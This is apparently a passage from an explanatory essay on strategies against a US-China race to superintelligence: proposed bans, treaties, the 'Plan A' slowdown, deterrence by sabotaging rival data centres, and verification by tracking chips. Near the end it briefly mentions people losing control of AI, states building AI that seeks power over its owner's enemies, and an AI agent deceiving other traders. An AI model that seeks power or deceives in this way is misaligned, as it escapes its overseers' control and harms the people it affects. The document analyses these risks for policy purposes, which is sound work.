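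*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* summarises a bill that Sanders and Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had set up rules and a review process. Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare with those for illegally developing nuclear weapons. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere.

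The bill's definition of superintelligence includes any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This is much broader than AI that greatly exceeds people at almost everything. The magazine Reason objected that the definition would criminalise today's AI. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported support from employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind but said the bill was unlikely to pass the then Republican-controlled Congress, which had struggled to agree on even milder rules. President Trump had also resisted calls for stronger oversight.

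A ban in the United States alone would leave Chinese developers free to continue, so some researchers want a treaty. In November 2025 one group published a full draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. It would ban training runs of more than a trillion trillion arithmetic operations, about a twentieth of what OpenAI probably used for GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. Owners would have to keep their AI chips in monitored data centres, except for sets no more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At realistic speeds, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the training limit. The group accepts that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, and would risk exposing secrets to inspectors.

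In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group known for its detailed scenarios, proposed that the United States and China act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents this "Plan A", described in *AI 2040*, as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to the summary in *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), AI would grow rapidly in the early 2030s. Developers would then pause at the level of a human genius while researchers worked on alignment (making AI reliably do what people intend), and would later deploy millions of these systems. Even with this slowdown, the economy would roughly double every year and only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with the group's Daniel Kokotajlo.

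Plan A would track 98.5% of AI chips at audited sites. If the world had 20 million of them, 300,000 would remain untracked, three times as many as xAI had in the giant data centre it opened in 2024. But even a cheat who gathered all 300,000 would have only about 1.5% as much computing power as the tracked sites. The other countries could probably overtake the cheat if they found the project early enough.

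Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that tracking cannot make the terms of a deal acceptable to both Washington and Beijing. Plan A would give China access to algorithms and time to catch up, which might persuade Beijing to sign but would probably make the deal unacceptable in Washington. If the deal instead preserved the American lead, Beijing would see it as "technologically enforced containment". Two states that both prefer a halt to a race can therefore still end up racing, because each holds out for its own terms.

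### Would rivals simply continue?

The usual objection to a halt is that China would carry on. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, which warned that a moratorium by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute cited Alibaba, a Chinese company whose chief executive had announced a roadmap towards superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment.

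Katzke and Futerman accept that superintelligence would bring dominance and argue that this is a reason not to race. If an American project would let the United States disarm China, China has a reason to attack the project before it is finished. They see only three ways the United States could avoid such an attack. China might not understand what superintelligence can do, but then it would not be racing and the United States would not need to race either. The United States might hide its project, but its electricity use, construction, supply chains and researchers' movements would probably give it away. Or China might hold off because it expected to win the race, but then the race would be too close for either side to be careful.

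Better security doesn't solve the problem either. If China can steal the American model, the lead disappears, and if it can't, it has a stronger reason to attack. Even if the United States won and kept control of its AI, the few people in charge of that AI could overpower Congress, the courts and the rest of the country, which would defeat the purpose of racing to protect democracy.

This is a good argument against racing, but it does not show that a state can safely hold back alone. If superintelligence brings total dominance, as Katzke and Futerman assume, a state that held back alone could be conquered, so each state would need to be very sure that the other was holding back too.

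*Against racing to AGI* reaches a similar conclusion in steps. It starts with the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to have in mind and changes one of them at a time. The table shows one state's payoff in each situation:

| | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The case for racing** | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| **A race is more dangerous than its supporters think** | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
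| **The winner may not gain dominance** | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| **Cooperation reduces the dangers** | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The first two rows are prisoner's dilemmas. In the third, racing is as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races, so a state with any doubt about its rival would still race. Only the last row is a trust game, in which a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back too is above one third. So the conclusion depends on the 2 extra points for cooperation. The paper justifies these points by the dangers that cooperation would reduce, including war. These benefits are plausible, but people who doubt that China would cooperate will doubt them too.

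The paper leaves aside the possibility that a race could be worse than domination by a rival. If it were, the payoff when both race would be below 0, and a state would do better to hold back even if its rival raced. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Safe Harmony.

Supporters of racing often answer that safety research needs advanced models to study. *Against racing to AGI* points out that much of this research consists of tests that show when a model has become too dangerous, which are of little use to a developer that cannot stop without falling behind. Racing also shortens the time researchers have to study each model before the next one replaces it, by half if development goes twice as fast.

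### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues, who include Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, don't expect a voluntary halt to last, because armies want the AI capabilities, such as hacking, that would trigger it. They propose deterrence instead. Any state that tries to gain dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argue that it already describes the position of the AI superpowers.

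For deterrence to work, states must be able to see one another's projects. Satellites can find large data centres, and spies can read developers' messages or break into their phones. States also need ways to threaten those projects. The paper describes an escalation ladder that begins with spying and continues with covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run so that the finished model performs badly. Open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants come next, followed by missile strikes on data centres and finally wider hostilities. Each government must also believe that its rival is able and willing to escalate in this way.

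Let q be the chance that a rival discovers a bid for dominance in time, and s the chance that its sabotage then succeeds. The bid fails with probability qs. If success would gain a state G and failure would cost it L, the threat deters the state when

qs × L > (1 − qs) × G, which gives qs > G/(G + L).

If a state sees the gain from success as equal to the loss from failure, a 50% chance of failure is enough to deter it from bidding for superintelligence. If it sees the gain as 99 times the loss, the chance has to be 99%. With an 80% chance of discovery and an 80% chance that sabotage then succeeds, a bid fails 64% of the time, which would deter a state only if it saw the gain as less than about 1.8 times the loss. A state that expects lasting dominance may see the gain as far larger than that. Sabotage would still disable most of the bids it failed to deter, but the remaining 36% could decide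 the race.

It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) observe in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI coding agents already do much of the engineering work at AI developers. Fully automated AI research may therefore arrive gradually, without an obvious moment at which to strike. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make clear in advance how they would escalate. They also propose using the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, which could distinguish a bid for dominance from a data centre that serves ordinary customers. This is a sensible way to avoid attacking the wrong target. But a government that knows how its rival would respond may still not know what would trigger that response.

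Escalation is a more serious danger. *Against racing to AGI* notes that even in wartime, cyberattacks have rarely done severe damage to a chosen target, and that AI may help developers fix the flaws such attacks exploit. If so, missiles would be the only credible threat left. A government could start a nuclear war by bombing a rival's data centre in the mistaken belief that a dangerous model was being trained there. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that missile strikes will probably be unnecessary. They recommend developing better cyberattacks and putting large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

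Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over work that looks harmless. They think an attack would be more likely if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. That makes the threat of attack least believable early on, when there would still be time for milder forms of sabotage.

A state could also hide its project or build it underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. It would be difficult to cool, and rivals could sabotage its construction or recruit people who work there. These are strong objections to building underground for as long as superintelligence requires enormous data centres. *Against racing to AGI* argues that better algorithms and chips will eventually make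 such data centres unnecessary, so deterrence can only buy time. Hendrycks and colleagues also regard deterrence as temporary and want states to use the time to develop inspections.

Deterrence has mixed effects on the incentive to cut safety. It makes a sprint less attractive, but a state that still sprints has a reason to work secretly and finish before anyone notices, with little outside review. *Against racing to AGI* adds that a long standoff could encourage states to build AI that strongly favours its owner and seeks power over the owner's enemies. Deterrence could therefore slow the race to superintelligence but increase the demand for ruthless AI, although the paper concedes that states might build such AI anyway.

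Halting and deterring rival projects overlap as strategies. Fudenberg and Koh read both Plan A and *Superintelligence Strategy* as relying on the threat to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centres. Katzke and Futerman think a treaty would need little enforcement, because no rational state with some trust in the others would break it. A treaty backed by inspections and the possibility of sabotage seems sturdier than one that relies on states acting rationally, and safer than sabotage based only on what spies find.

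### Trying to win by a safe distance

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for outrunning China. Rendall and colleagues quote his argument that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". He argued that the United States could use part of its lead to make its AI safe at the most dangerous stage, then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. The model by Armstrong and colleagues supports part of this argument, because in it a larger lead makes the leader more careful.

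A country that plans to pause for safety work needs a lead that lasts longer than the work. A country 12 months ahead can pause for six and still finish first. If the work takes 18 months, or a spy steals the model, the country is back in a close race. *Against racing to AGI* expresses doubt that AI companies will soon be able to prevent theft by a determined state. A leading country that fears theft or sabotage may also be afraid to pause, however far ahead it seems.

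Export controls are the main tool for lengthening the lead. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, which leaves Chinese developers with less computing power for training and running models. Rendall and colleagues note that by October 2026 the United States had repeatedly loosened the controls, for example by allowing some sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chip. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that Chinese researchers have been very inventive despite having far less computing power, so a shortage of chips slows them but does not necessarily stop them.

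Rendall and colleagues warn that the United States could lose a race, that the race could start a war, and that people could lose control of the winning AI. They also question what a victorious United States would do. Aschenbrenner's plan requires China to let the American project finish and then accept American terms, and it requires a leader that cares about safety. In their view, the Trump administration has announced that it wants "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned.

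They also argue that China is not obviously trying to build superintelligence first. They see neither the secrecy nor the control over technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and they quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence is almost entirely an American construction. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* similarly describes Chinese policy as treating AI more as a means to economic growth than as an end in itself. Public evidence can't rule out a secret project, and Alibaba's plans show that at least one large Chinese company wants to build superintelligence. But if China's government is still undecided, an American sprint could persuade it to race.

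Export controls can have the same effect. Americans may see them as a way to gain time for safety, but a Chinese official could reasonably see them as an attempt to keep China permanently weaker. They also encourage China to make its own chips, which outsiders would find harder to count than chips from foreign suppliers. Export controls that lengthen the lead now could therefore make a later agreement harder to verify.

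Rendall and colleagues suggest that the United States freely share what it learns about AI safety, since no country benefits when a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The Carnegie Endowment makes a similar case for exchanging safety tests and notes that future breakthroughs may come from China. Stafford and colleagues' warning about risk compensation still applies, because safer methods could lead both sides to deploy systems they would otherwise hold back. But sharing safety research, unlike imposing chip controls, gives neither side a new reason to fear the other.

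### Counting chips and data centres

All three strategies depend on knowing what a rival is building. Inspectors can check for the chips, electricity and buildings that AI needs, though they can't count ideas or lines of code. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. A data centre with 100,000 H100 chips uses about 140 megawatts, including servers and cooling, which is more than 100,000 American homes use. A site that size is very hard to hide from satellites.

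Hendrycks and colleagues propose treating AI chips somewhat like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that records each chip and its buyer, and owners would have to report every resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres, and tamper-evident cameras would show that the chips were still there. When a chip wore out, officials would watch it being destroyed so that nobody could resell it. These measures are mainly meant to keep chips from terrorists and smugglers, but they would also help two governments check each other.

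Chips could also help prove their location. A computer at a known location sends the chip a random number, and the chip returns it with a digital signature that no other chip can produce. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up, because nothing travels faster than light. If the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip must therefore be within 300 kilometres of the computer. This is accurate enough to show which country a chip is in, but not which building.

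Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that the chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would later show how it had trained the model to inspectors, who would repeat small parts of the training to see whether the snapshots matched. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI inspector could examine a data centre's code and report only whether the data centre was following the rules, so no human inspector would learn its secrets.

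| | What it shows | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| **Satellite images and power use** | Where the large data centres are | Available now |
| **Sales records, visits and cameras** | Whether declared chips are still in place | Familiar methods, but no US-Chinese system uses them for AI |
| **Location checks** | Roughly where a chip is | Possible with software updates to some existing chips |
| **Workload checks** | Whether chips are training a banned model | One or two years of development, by Plan A's estimate |

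Inspections are difficult because inspectors must see enough to confirm compliance without learning military secrets. Katzke and Futerman expect this to be easier for superintelligence than for AI in general. A superintelligence project would need the very largest data centres, and states could keep those separate from the computers that run their military AI. But developers often use the same chips to train models and to serve customers. Much of reinforcement learning consists of having a model write answers, as it does for customers, so power use alone may not show whether the chips are being used for training or for serving customers.

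Even so, inspectors would get far more warning than with drones, whose owners can remove the need for human approval with a software update. A large data centre usually takes a year or more to build, and a major training run takes months. In the earlier trust game, a 99% chance of discovering cheating in time was enough for two very distrustful states to hold back. Verifying computing power might come close to that level of detection as long as superintelligence still requires huge data centres.

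Progress in AI will weaken this kind of verification. Suppose a banned model needs 100,000 chips today, and better training methods reduce that number by two thirds every year. After five years the model would need about 400 chips, which would fit in one large room, and after ten years it would need two. If AI made the research ten times faster, the first five years of improvements would take six months. Developers may also learn to divide a training run among many small sites. Plan A assumes the world has about ten years before people can build powerful AI on computers that nobody can track. The draft treaty would therefore also ban research into some more efficient training methods, but enforcing that ban brings back the problem of inspecting ideas.

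Counting chips does not reveal how anyone uses a finished model. Training a model may take tens of thousands of chips, but running a single copy may take only a server or two. The same server can answer customers' questions, place misleading orders or choose targets for drones, using about the same amount of electricity for each. A complete register of the world's chips could expose a secret superintelligence project, but it would not show whether an officer had approved a strike or a fund had let its agent deceive other traders.
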